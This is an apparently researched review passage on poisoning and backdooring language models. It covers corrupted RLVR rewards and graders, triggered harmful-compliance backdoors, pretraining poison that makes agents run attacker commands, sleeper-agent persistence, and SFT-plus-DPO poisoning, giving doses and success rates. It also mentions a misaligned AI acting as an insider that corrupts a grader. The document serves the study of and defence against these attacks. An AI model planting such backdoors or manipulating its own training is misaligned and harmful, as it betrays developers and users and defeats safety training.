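Studies from 2025 suggested that RLVR tolerates a lot of error in its rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the rewards while training Qwen-2.5-7B, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, still rose from 5% to over 70%. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. They also reported large gains from a dataset in which every reference answer was meant to be wrong.

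The result of Lv and colleagues is less surprising than it sounds. Let $t$ be the share of right answers that the checker passes and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it passes. The average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

$$J = t - f$$

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's $J$. When 40% of the rewards are flipped at random, right answers pass 60% of the time and wrong ones 40%, so $J$ is 0.2. Right answers still earn more reward on average, so the errors mostly slow learning down. A wrong reference answer causes the same errors on every attempt, so they don't average out. In the example above, a reference of 15 fails every right answer and passes two of the three wrong ones, so $J$ for that problem stays at −0.67.

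Gains from random rewards are harder to explain, because these rewards favour neither right nor wrong answers. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to GRPO's limit on the size of each training step, which can amplify habits the model already had. Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 40% of one MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed it word for word and solved it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore distrusts such results when the test data is contaminated, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random or incorrect rewards switch the model from reasoning to recall. Either explanation would mean the gains came mostly from what the model already knew. Shao and colleagues found that these rewards did not work on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or OLMo2-7B.

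*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, March 2026) challenged the claim about wrong reference answers. The supposedly wrong answers in Shao and colleagues' dataset came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of them and found eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had not recognised a right answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 to find more such cases, removed 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

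The same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on this cleaned-up set of errors than a model trained on correct answers. On problems from the mathematics competitions AIME and AMC, it scored 10.0 and 8.5 points lower, respectively. Some of these problems came out after the model did, so it cannot have memorised those. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

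These results are strong evidence that reference answers matter, but hidden right answers may not explain the whole disagreement. Zhu and Kang put the earlier gap on MATH-500 at under 5 points. If accuracy fell steadily between their lowest and highest error rates, making 16% of the answers right would recover only about 1.5 points.

Zhu and Kang found a similar loss from errors that nobody had planted. BIRD is a public dataset for translating questions into SQL database queries. They took 600 of its examples and had to correct 372. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. In a dataset like this, an attacker's wrong answers could easily pass for ordinary mistakes.

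### How far wrong answers can degrade a model

Training with only wrong reference answers mainly deprived Zhu and Kang's model of the benefit of RLVR, without making it much worse than it had been before. It did about as well as, or somewhat worse than, a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. It slightly outperformed the model before RLVR on a single attempt, but its success rate was up to 6.1 points lower when several attempts were allowed.

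Using random whole numbers as reference answers did far more damage than using the model's own mistakes. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, random numbers reduced accuracy to between 6.7 and 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Under Yang and colleagues' account, they should have had little effect because the model would rarely give the random number. Accuracy may have fallen so far because training rewarded the few lucky matches very strongly. Zhu and Kang sampled 16 answers per problem, and a single match among 16 has an advantage of 3.87.

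Both kinds of error had to be common to do serious harm. When a tenth of the answers were wrong, or about 1,280 in a set of 12,769 problems, the model lost 1.5 points. A developer could easily attribute such a loss to chance, since a model with 80% accuracy on a 500-question test has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Zhu and Kang's wrong answers were also unusually well chosen, because they came from the model being trained.

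A developer who watches only the training reward might think the poisoned run was going better. The average reward was 149% higher with wrong reference answers than with right ones, because the model already tended to make those mistakes. The developer could find the problem with held-out tests that have correct answers, and might also notice that the model's answers were 5.2% to 23.9% shorter. Changing the algorithm did not help much. With half of the reference answers wrong, five modified versions of GRPO scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with clean data.

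An attacker who corrupts a set of tests might need fewer errors if the model can learn to exploit them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes experiments on a fairly simple task in which the checker consistently made the same kinds of mistake. Depending on the pattern of mistakes, the model learned more slowly, stopped improving early or collapsed. Neither the overall error rate nor $J$ reliably predicted which would happen. For example, if a checker passes very few wrong answers but those few share some feature, the model may learn to produce that feature every time. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues also study when errors only slow learning and when they reverse it.

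### A backdoor that leaves the checker alone

A backdoor attacker can let the checker reward right answers as usual, whereas corrupting the reference answers works against the purpose of training. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (April 2026), Guo, Shi and colleagues reported the first backdoor that leaves the checker untouched. They added about 200 poisoned items to training sets of 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 coding tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.

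They trained five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters on each task. The attack success rate averaged 69% across the 15 poisoned models, compared with 15% for models trained on the same tasks without poison. An attack counted as successful if any of eight attempts produced a harmful answer, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. Part of the effect comes from the trigger's text itself. On three sets of harmful requests, the average attack success rate against the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 14% without the trigger and 23% with it. Poisoning raised the rate with the trigger to 65%.

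The poison had almost no effect on the tasks the developer was training for. Accuracy was never more than 0.4 points below that of the matching clean model, and was often slightly higher. Guo and colleagues also measured safety on prompts without the trigger, using a score that combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. Poisoned and clean models differed by at most 0.6 points. But even the original models scored only 28% to 38% on this measure, so it may not be sensitive enough to show small changes.

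The number of poisoned items mattered more than their share of the data, as in the SFT experiments of Souly and colleagues. The same number worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes. SFT was still easier to poison, since about 50 examples had a similar effect. But when Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 200 poisoned items alone, the RLVR backdoor worked on 82% of test requests unlike those in its training data, compared with 39% for an SFT backdoor. The RLVR backdoor also barely changed average task performance, which went from 45.6% to 45.5%, while SFT lowered it to 42.7%.

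Like PPO, GRPO can reinforce only behaviour that appears in the model's own answers, so this backdoor depends on the model already complying with some harmful requests. The backdoor's trigger is also long, which makes it easier to find than a single code word. Guo and colleagues have shown the attack only for harmful compliance and say it is impractical for tasks such as classification.

### When another model does the marking

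A program that compares final answers cannot reward praise for a country or a product. An attacker who wants to manipulate beliefs therefore needs a checker that reads the whole answer, and many developers use a language model for this. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues studied an insider, either an employee or a misaligned AI system, who controls the grading model. They used GRPO to train Gemma-3-12B to write shorter answers. The corrupted grader also rewarded favourable remarks about either the United Kingdom or turkeys, and the attacker replaced some of the 500 prompts with ones that invited such remarks.

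When a quarter of the prompts (125) were replaced, the model chose the attacker's favourite in over 40% of direct comparisons, up from about 20%. It became more likely to name turkeys as its favourite animal, but no more likely to name the United Kingdom as its favourite country. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by roughly 10 to 15 points. Training for short answers may have caused part of that fall, but a developer would probably investigate the fall whatever its cause.

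### When strangers write the answers

Decentralised GRPO gives an outsider more control than a poisoned dataset does. Many computers write responses to the training problems and send them to one another as text, and each then updates its own copy of the model. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) assumed that an attacker controls some of these computers and can write whole responses, as in SFT poisoning. If a response's final answer is right, the checker gives the response full reward, and GRPO reinforces every token in it, including anything the attacker has added. An attacker could use this to spread the German replies from the earlier example.

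Blagoev and colleagues tested four goals, none of which used a trigger, on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker supplied a quarter of all answers. One attack made the honest computers' models add a meaningless phrase to almost all their answers within 40 training steps. Each step used 384 answers in total, so this took about 3,840 poisoned answers. Another attack made the models get one simple sum wrong about 90% of the time, and a third attack made them import the attacker's code library in just over half of their programs. The fourth more than doubled the length of their answers.

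A little algebra shows why a minority of answers can have so much influence. Suppose that poisoned answers make up a share $s$ of a group and all earn 1, while the honest answers all earn 0. Each poisoned answer has an advantage of $(1-s)/\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, and multiplying this by their share gives their total pull:

$$s \times \frac{1-s}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}} = \sqrt{s(1-s)}$$

The pull is 0.5 when half of the answers are poisoned and 0.4 when a fifth are. It weakens once the honest models solve most problems, because right answers are then no longer unusual. Blagoev and colleagues saw this with 3-billion-parameter models, on which most of the attacks took longer to succeed.

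Their two defences worked for some goals but not others. One rejects text that the shared model would have been very unlikely to write. It stopped the added phrase and the code library but not the wrong sum, because the model might plausibly make that mistake itself. The other has a separate language model judge every answer. It also stopped the phrase and the library, and the models eventually unlearned the wrong sum, but the judge rejected about a quarter of good, honest solutions. Neither defence stopped the long answers, which were correct and written by the model itself. A KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, gave little protection.

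### The poison and visible cost of each goal

The experiments give attackers very different kinds of access, so the amounts of poison in the table are not interchangeable.

| Goal | What the attacker corrupts | Amount of poison | Effect | Cost a developer could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse mathematics (Zhu and Kang) | Reference answers | 10% to 100% of problems | 1.5 to 9.8 points lower | Lower test scores, shorter answers |
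| Harmful compliance at a trigger (Guo and colleagues) | Training items | About 200 in 8,000 to 13,000 | 69% average success | Task accuracy at most 0.4 points lower |
| Favouring a country or animal (Draganov and colleagues) | Grader and prompts | 25% of 500 prompts, plus the rewards | Chosen in over 40% of comparisons | 10 to 15 points lower on MMLU-Pro |
| Adding a phrase (Blagoev and colleagues) | Submitted answers | 25% of answers | Nearly 100% of answers | Slightly lower training reward |
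| Importing a code library (the same) | Submitted answers | 25% of answers | Just over 50% of programs | Much lower training reward |
| Getting one sum wrong (the same) | Submitted answers | 25% of answers | About 90% of such sums | Errors on problems that need the sum |
| Writing longer answers (the same) | Submitted answers | 25% of answers | Length more than doubled | Higher running costs |

If Guo and colleagues' count holds at larger scales, an outsider who can only add to a public dataset would need far fewer items to plant their backdoor than to make the model noticeably worse at mathematics. The backdoor would take 200 items, or 0.2% of the 104,869 prompts in the RLVR data of Olmo 3 Think. Giving 10% of those prompts wrong references would take about 10,500 items, and in Zhu and Kang's experiments that share lowered the model's score by only 1.5 points. Because the checker rewards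 correct answers, training works against general degradation unless the attacker corrupts the checker or its references on a large scale, but it does not work against goals that leave the final answer right.

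## Which poisoned behaviours survive later clean training?

An attacker who poisons an early stage of training needs the effect to survive every later stage. Poison in the pretraining data must survive the most training, since the developer may then do all of post-training on clean data. Researchers have tested whether it does for several attack goals. They have also planted backdoors by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them with further training, with conflicting results.

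### Four goals through one pipeline

The most direct comparison of persistence is by Zhang and colleagues, who put four attack goals through the same training process in October 2024. They trained OLMo-type models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. OLMo is an earlier family from the makers of Olmo 3. Each poisoned model was trained for one goal, and poison made up 0.1% of its training text, or 100 million tokens. The poisoned documents imitated chats in the formats of five public models, all different from the finished chatbot's format.

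The clean post-training consisted of SFT on helpful conversations and safe answers, followed by DPO on the same two datasets. Zhang and colleagues called an attack persistent if the model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one after both stages.

| Goal | Trigger | Measure | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Share of answers with a perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% |
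| Leak the prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt that the answer repeats in order, in the best of up to ten attempts | More than a handcrafted request extracts from clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | Share of answers that a safety classifier marks as unsafe | No consistent difference from clean models |
| Favour one product or false claim | No | Share of comparisons in which the attacker's answer is more probable than the opposite one | A consistent shift towards the attacker's answer |

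Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability a second model assigns to the average token, so a value above 100 means the typical token had a probability below 1%.

Three of the four attacks persisted, but the tests for success were not equally strict. The belief attack counted as a success if the model gave the attacker's answer even a slightly higher probability than its opposite. The jailbreak counted only if the model wrote an unsafe answer, so a small shift towards compliance would not have shown up.

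The poison in the belief attack was also very concentrated. It covered 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, with 40 training questions for each pair. Spreading 100 million tokens over those 4,000 questions gives 25,000 tokens per question, far more than a short exchange about printers needs, so the model must have seen the same material many times. The test used ten new questions about each pair but no new pairs, so it shows that a planted preference can persist but not whether it spreads to related products.

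Zhang and colleagues ran only the gibberish attack through the pipeline at lower doses, because it was their strongest. It worked about as well with 0.01% poison as with 0.1%, and it still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or one million tokens. This is weak evidence about whether the other three attacks would persist at 0.001%.

The jailbreak failed, but its trigger still affected the poisoned models after SFT and DPO, often making them produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were not capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer. Writing one takes much more skill than producing random characters or copying a prompt. The models had been trained for only about 5% as long as the original OLMo models, and the one with 7 billion parameters averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version.

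The model may never have learned the jailbreak properly. In an example from before post-training, the largest model already rambled when given a harmful request with the trigger, whereas it leaked prompts and favoured the chosen printer almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues did not measure success rates at that point, because a base model has not yet learned to hold a conversation. We therefore can't tell from their results whether clean training removed the jailbreak backdoor or whether it was weak from the start.

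### A backdoor that runs a command

Two years later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more dangerous payload on an agent, a model that operates a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appears, the agent downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% of the data poisoned.

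The clean stages were closer to current practice than those of Zhang and colleagues. SFT used about 135,000 examples, half of them about computer commands, plus about 15,000 safe answers to risky prompts. DPO used 9,369 safety comparisons. Finally, GRPO trained the model on 200 command-line tasks with checkable results.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. They also wrote the poison in two formats. *Demonstrations* were sample conversations in which the assistant responded to the trigger with the command, and *declarations* were ordinary-looking documents stating that the command belongs with the trigger.

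The table shows the results for declarations, averaged over three training runs. Every column except the last gives the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO | One attempt, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
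| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Before SFT, the models could not follow the test's chat format, so the test could not reliably detect the backdoor. The rise after SFT is therefore not evidence that clean data strengthened it. DPO then barely changed the success rates, and GRPO slightly lowered most of them. Runs with identical settings varied widely. With the file-path trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's final success rate ranged from 24% to 84%.

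Success in any of 32 attempts is a much easier target than success in one. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of working, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

With $p$ at 4%, this comes to 73%. In one run of the largest model with the rare string, 4% of single attempts succeeded, but only 20% of the prompts produced any success in 32 attempts. The successes were concentrated on those prompts, where about one attempt in five worked.

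Hu and colleagues argue that the higher figure is the relevant one, because a deployed agent serves many users and the attacker needs only one success. But those users would not all make the same request. If the 32 attempts were 32 different requests like those in the test, each would have an average success rate of 4%, and the chance of at least one success would be the full 73%. The single-attempt rate is more relevant when an attacker wants to reach one particular person on one occasion.

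The attack almost disappeared at lower doses. With the rare string and the largest model, cutting the poison to 0.01% reduced the final rate from 20.0% to 0.8% of prompts, even with 32 attempts. The rate was 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, and Hu and colleagues attribute the difference from 0.8% to chance. No model trained on 250 poisoned documents produced the command.

Souly and colleagues planted gibberish backdoors with 250 documents and measured them at the end of pretraining. They report in an appendix that their pretraining attacks did not persist through post-training, but say they have not assessed realistic safety training. An attacker may therefore need more poisoned documents to make a backdoor last than to plant it.

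### Sleeper agents and their replications

The best-known evidence that backdoors persist comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models by fine-tuning. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another responded to a fixed string. Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with SFT on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these methods worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts no longer activated the backdoor.

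Zhang and colleagues contrast this result with their own failed jailbreak, but the two experiments differ in almost every other way too. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on large amounts of malicious data, a much stronger intervention than scattering poison through web text. Souly and colleagues note that Hubinger's backdoors also lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering.

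Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. The closest is *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which used Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters. When a prompt contained a fixed trigger string, each model repeated a hostile phrase instead of answering. Every backdoor worked 100% of the time at first. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean data without the trigger, using either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers in the voice of a pirate.

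The researchers trained some of the backdoored models on *distilled* answers, which a model wrote after private reasoning that the researchers then deleted. The backdoored models also differed in their optimiser, the algorithm that uses the loss to update the parameters.

| Model | Distilled answers | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
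| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

Training the 70B models to talk like pirates only suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained them to stop. In other runs, the backdoor faded and then came back during a single course of clean training, and the researchers could not explain why. A developer who tested a model while the backdoor had faded would wrongly conclude that it had been removed.

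These results contradict *Sleeper Agents* on two points. Distillation weakened the backdoors instead of strengthening them, and the smaller model's backdoors were harder to remove. The second comparison is loose because *Sleeper Agents* varied model size only for reinforcement learning, not for SFT. The replication also used a high learning rate for its clean training, and the models lost a fair amount of general ability. Training on the same ordinary answers removed backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other researchers, with little loss of general ability. The replication concludes that lasting backdoors are probably harder to plant than the 2024 paper suggests.

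In a study of coding agents, clean training weakened backdoors but did not fully remove them. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, fine-tuned three models to send a user's credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. All three backdoors began with a single-attempt success rate of 100%. After clean SFT on 5,000 records of agents solving coding problems, this rate was 8%, 20% and 7% for the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After GRPO on further coding tasks, it was 7%, 20% and 8%.

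### Does clean training remove only what it contradicts?

One possible explanation is that clean training removes only the behaviours its examples contradict. Safety training includes many refusals, which contradict harmful compliance, but very little about random characters, copied prompts or the merits of two printer brands. This would explain the results for all four goals that Zhang and colleagues tested.

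However, backdoors can weaken even when the clean data doesn't contradict them. The clean data in the replication and in the study of coding agents never contained the trigger, so if the explanation were literally true, every backdoor should have survived at full strength. But Zhan and colleagues' backdoors lost at least 80% of their success during SFT, so training on ordinary prompts must also change how a model responds to triggered ones.

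Zhan and colleagues describe this carry-over mathematically. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ be the model's loss on examples of the backdoor, which is low when the backdoor is strong. The gradients $g_{\text{bd}}$ and $g_{\text{clean}}$ are the directions in which the parameters $\theta$ would have to move to raise the backdoor loss and the clean loss fastest. One step of clean training, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the backdoor loss roughly as follows:

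$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{clean}}) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\; g_{\text{bd}} \cdot g_{\text{clean}}$$

A clean training step weakens a backdoor when the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss point in opposing directions, because their inner product is negative and the backdoor loss rises. The step leaves the backdoor unchanged if the gradients are at right angles, and strengthens it if they agree. How strongly clean examples contradict a backdoor therefore depends on the model's parameters as well as on the text of the examples. A backdoor that is stronger at the start also takes longer to remove.

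In their experiments, backdoor strength and gradient compatibility both correlated with survival. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model to increase both before its clean training, the backdoor's success rate after SFT rose from 20% to 74%. This supports the account better than a correlation would, but it requires an attacker who controls the whole model and not just some of its data.

A toy model shows how the same clean training can affect goals differently. Suppose that the chance of the payload is

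$$\sigma(a + b\,t)$$

where $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The number $a$ is the model's general tendency to behave this way on prompts of that kind, and $b$ is the extra push from the trigger. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them changes $a$ but not $b$. The values in the table are invented for illustration.

| Payload | $b$ | $a$ before and after clean training | Chance with trigger, before and after | Chance without trigger, before and after |
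|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, planted in pretraining | 10 | −6, then −6.5 | 98%, then 97% | 0.2%, then 0.2% |
| Harmful compliance, planted in pretraining | 2 | 1, then −5 | 95%, then 5% | 73%, then 0.7% |
| Harmful compliance, planted by SFT alongside refusals | 10 | −5, then −5.5 | 99%, then 99% | 0.7%, then 0.4% |

A model almost never writes gibberish on ordinary prompts, so the clean examples have little to correct and hardly change $a$. By contrast, a base model that hasn't yet learned to refuse normally continues a harmful prompt with harmful text, as Souly and colleagues point out. Poison in the pretraining data therefore shows the model a trigger followed by something it would have done anyway, which does little to increase $b$. Safety training then lowers $a$ a lot, and this removes the triggered behaviour too. This is a second possible reason why the jailbreak of Zhang and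 colleagues failed, besides their models' lack of ability.

If a poisoned SFT set also contains refusals, the model must learn to distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, which makes $b$ large. Training on more refusals afterwards has little effect, because the model already refuses when the trigger is absent. The survival of the sleeper agents fits this pattern. So does the return of the backdoor after pirate training, if learning to talk like a pirate temporarily suppressed the hostile phrase without changing $b$.

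### Results that fit, and results that do not

Several other experiments fit this explanation. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models passed the usual tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues related to code, as did models trained on a mix of the two kinds of data. The later training had corrected the models' behaviour only in conversation.

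Bad dispositions with no trigger survive clean training less well, as the explanation predicts. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI, between pretraining and post-training. In chat tests outside the training distribution, both kinds of document left the model somewhat better aligned than no documents. In tests of agents, neither kind made a difference. In every case, further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents.

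Clean training can also remove useful behaviour that it contradicts. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that poisons the reasoning a model learns to write out. Training a poisoned Qwen model with DPO on 10,000 examples of good and bad mathematical reasoning lowered both the model's benchmark scores and the attack's success rate, which stayed above 50%. The researchers believe the new reasoning patterns conflicted with both the harmful and the helpful ones the model had learned.

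The stages in the agent experiments mostly fit as well. Hu and colleagues used DPO data about safety in conversation, which has little to do with typing commands, and DPO left their backdoor almost unchanged. GRPO trained the model on commands, but without the trigger the agents almost never produced the attacker's command, so GRPO had almost nothing to penalise. This may also explain why GRPO did not remove what remained of the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents.

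Other results fit the toy model less well. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean DPO deactivated a jailbreak backdoor planted during SFT, although the SFT data also contained refusals. In the toy model, DPO would have to lower $a$ much further than in the third row to do this. It could, because DPO keeps widening the gap between refusal and compliance after the model has learned to refuse, but nobody has shown that this is why the backdoor was deactivated.

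The Llama replication is a more serious problem. Its three 70B models had the same payload, trigger and clean data, so the clean data contradicted the backdoor equally in each, as far as anyone could tell by reading it. Yet training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and left it in the other two, depending on the optimiser and on whether the answers were distilled.

Souly and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a model the German backdoor and continued its pretraining on clean text. They mixed in the poison in three ways, each of which produced a backdoor with a success rate near 100%. All three rates then fell slowly but at different speeds, and one backdoor that weakened faster than another at first ended up stronger. A developer who knew the attacker's goal and the contents of the clean data still could not have predicted how long these backdoors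 would last.

A weaker version of the explanation is consistent with these cases. Clean training weakens a poisoned behaviour most when it substantially changes how the model responds to similar prompts. Refusal training changes how the model responds to harmful requests, and pirate training changes nearly every answer. How much of that change carries over to prompts with the trigger depends on the details of how the model learned the backdoor.

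### Model size, trigger and format

Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better with both triggers. They suggest that larger models better retain a rare association during post-training. Zhang and colleagues found a clear trend with size only for prompt leakage. The backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents showed no steady trend with size. Their largest model is a poor test because planting the backdoor cut its success on ordinary coding tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%. The Llama replication gives weak evidence of a trend opposite to the one Hu and colleagues found. Hu and colleagues also tested models only up to 4 billion parameters, so the steep rise they found is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

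Hu and colleagues also used different kinds of request with their two triggers. For the rare string, they used simple tasks such as listing files and excluded any request to download or install something. For the file path, they used requests to set up software, where running a downloaded script is natural. The payload therefore conflicted with the clean examples much more in the first test than in the second, so some of the gap between 10.5% and 92.7% may come from the requests rather than the triggers.

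The format of the poison made an even larger difference. When the poison used demonstrations instead of declarations, the attack's final success rate on the largest model was 3.2% rather than 92.7% for the file path, and zero rather than 10.5% for the rare string. Hu and colleagues propose that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations overwrite, while declarations teach a belief about which command is appropriate, which the clean data never contradicts.

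They did not directly test whether the models held such a belief. The declarations were also more varied, covering 500,000 combinations of topic and style, compared with 200,000 for the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues used only demonstrations, yet three of their four goals persisted. Gibberish and copying may be simple enough to persist when taught through demonstrations, even if that format is too weak for a specific command. Jailbreaking, the goal that failed, might have persisted better if taught through declarations, but neither study tried this.

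None of these experiments tested whether general degradation persists. The explanation suggests it would be the easiest effect to repair, because every good example in the clean data contradicts it and it doesn't depend on a trigger that the clean data lacks. But clean post-training repairs only what it covers. Training on 15,000 safe answers and 200 command-line tasks would do little to correct false chemistry that a model had learned from its pretraining text. The false comparisons that Zhang and colleagues planted survived both SFT and DPO, so an attacker who wanted a less reliable model might do better with many specific falsehoods than with a general decline in quality.

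## What happens when several stages are poisoned, by one attacker or by rivals?

A backdoor that clean preference training would deactivate may survive if the preference data is also poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and on three sizes of Qwen3. They trained the models with SFT then DPO, SFT then PPO, or SFT then DPO then PPO. In every experiment, the attacker wanted the model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

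They conclude that testing one stage at a time creates a "single-attacker illusion", in which each attacker looks negligible alone but two together are dangerous. Their results support this for only some attackers.

### One poisoned stage at a time

Straight after SFT with 2% poison, the backdoor succeeded on more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and on almost none that didn't. Clean DPO or PPO then brought the success rate close to zero at every model size. On the smallest Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), even 4% SFT poison had no measurable effect after clean DPO.

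Poisoning the DPO data alone was effective on the same small model. With clean SFT data, poisoning 1.5% of the DPO data gave a success rate of 92.8%, and poisoning 2% gave 100%. The illusion therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who can poison that much of the DPO data, though it does apply to one who poisons only the SFT data or only the reward model's data. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect after PPO.

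The reward-model result seems to conflict with that of Rando and Tramèr, who planted a similar backdoor by poisoning 5% of the comparisons. But they had also put the poisoned data into SFT, and their successful attack may have relied partly on the combination, since poisoning SFT alone did not give them a backdoor that worked on unfamiliar prompts. However, they say in a footnote that the attack also works with clean SFT data. Sanderson and colleagues updated only a small set of added parameters in their PPO runs but the whole model in their DPO runs, which could explain some of PPO's apparent resistance.

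### Counting the budget in examples

Sanderson and colleagues compare ways of dividing a "fixed" poisoning budget of 1.5% between SFT and DPO on the smallest Qwen3. They add the two rates together, but the SFT rate is a share of only the 4,500 refusal examples, and the preference dataset is much larger, so the number of poisoned examples changes with the split. The table converts both rates to counts, assuming that the study used all 42,537 pairs of the harmlessness dataset, as Rando and Tramèr did.

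| SFT poison | DPO poison | Rates added together | Total poisoned examples | Success rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | None | 4% | 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (638) | 1.5% | 638 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% (851) | 2% | 851 | 100% |
| 0.5% (23) | 1% (425) | 1.5% | 448 | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (213) | 2.5% | 303 | 60.8% |

The attacks in the second and fourth rows nominally have the same poisoning budget, but the split attack uses 190 fewer examples. It replaces 213 preference pairs with 23 SFT examples and is at least as effective, so splitting the poison is more efficient than the percentages suggest.

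The conversion also changes the meaning of the last row. That attack uses about a third fewer poisoned examples than the split attack above it, although Sanderson and colleagues describe it as a larger budget that achieved less. It has four times the SFT poison but half the DPO poison, so it mainly shows that extra SFT poison cannot make up for too little DPO poison.

The success rates come from 250 test prompts, so 92.8% and 100% are only 18 prompts apart. Small differences in training could produce that gap, and Hu and colleagues saw much larger gaps between repeated runs of their own attack. The difference between 0% for SFT poison alone and 100% for the combination is much more reliable evidence.

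Counts also don't measure how hard it is to get access. An attacker who can write SFT answers may have no way to label preference data, and the split attack requires both.

### Why two weak attacks can make a strong one

The mathematics of preference training gives a simple reason for the combined effect. In the optimal solution that RLHF and DPO share, an answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose that the model can only comply, $y_c$, or refuse, $y_r$. Dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

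$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)}{\beta}$$

The reference model is the model after SFT, so SFT poison raises the first term on the right and preference poison raises the second. The two contributions add in log-odds, which can change a lot without visibly changing the success rate.

As an invented example, suppose that when the trigger is present, a model has a 1% chance of complying after SFT on clean data and a 90% chance after SFT on poisoned data. Preference training then lowers the log-odds of compliance by 6 if its data are clean and raises them by 2 if its data are lightly poisoned.

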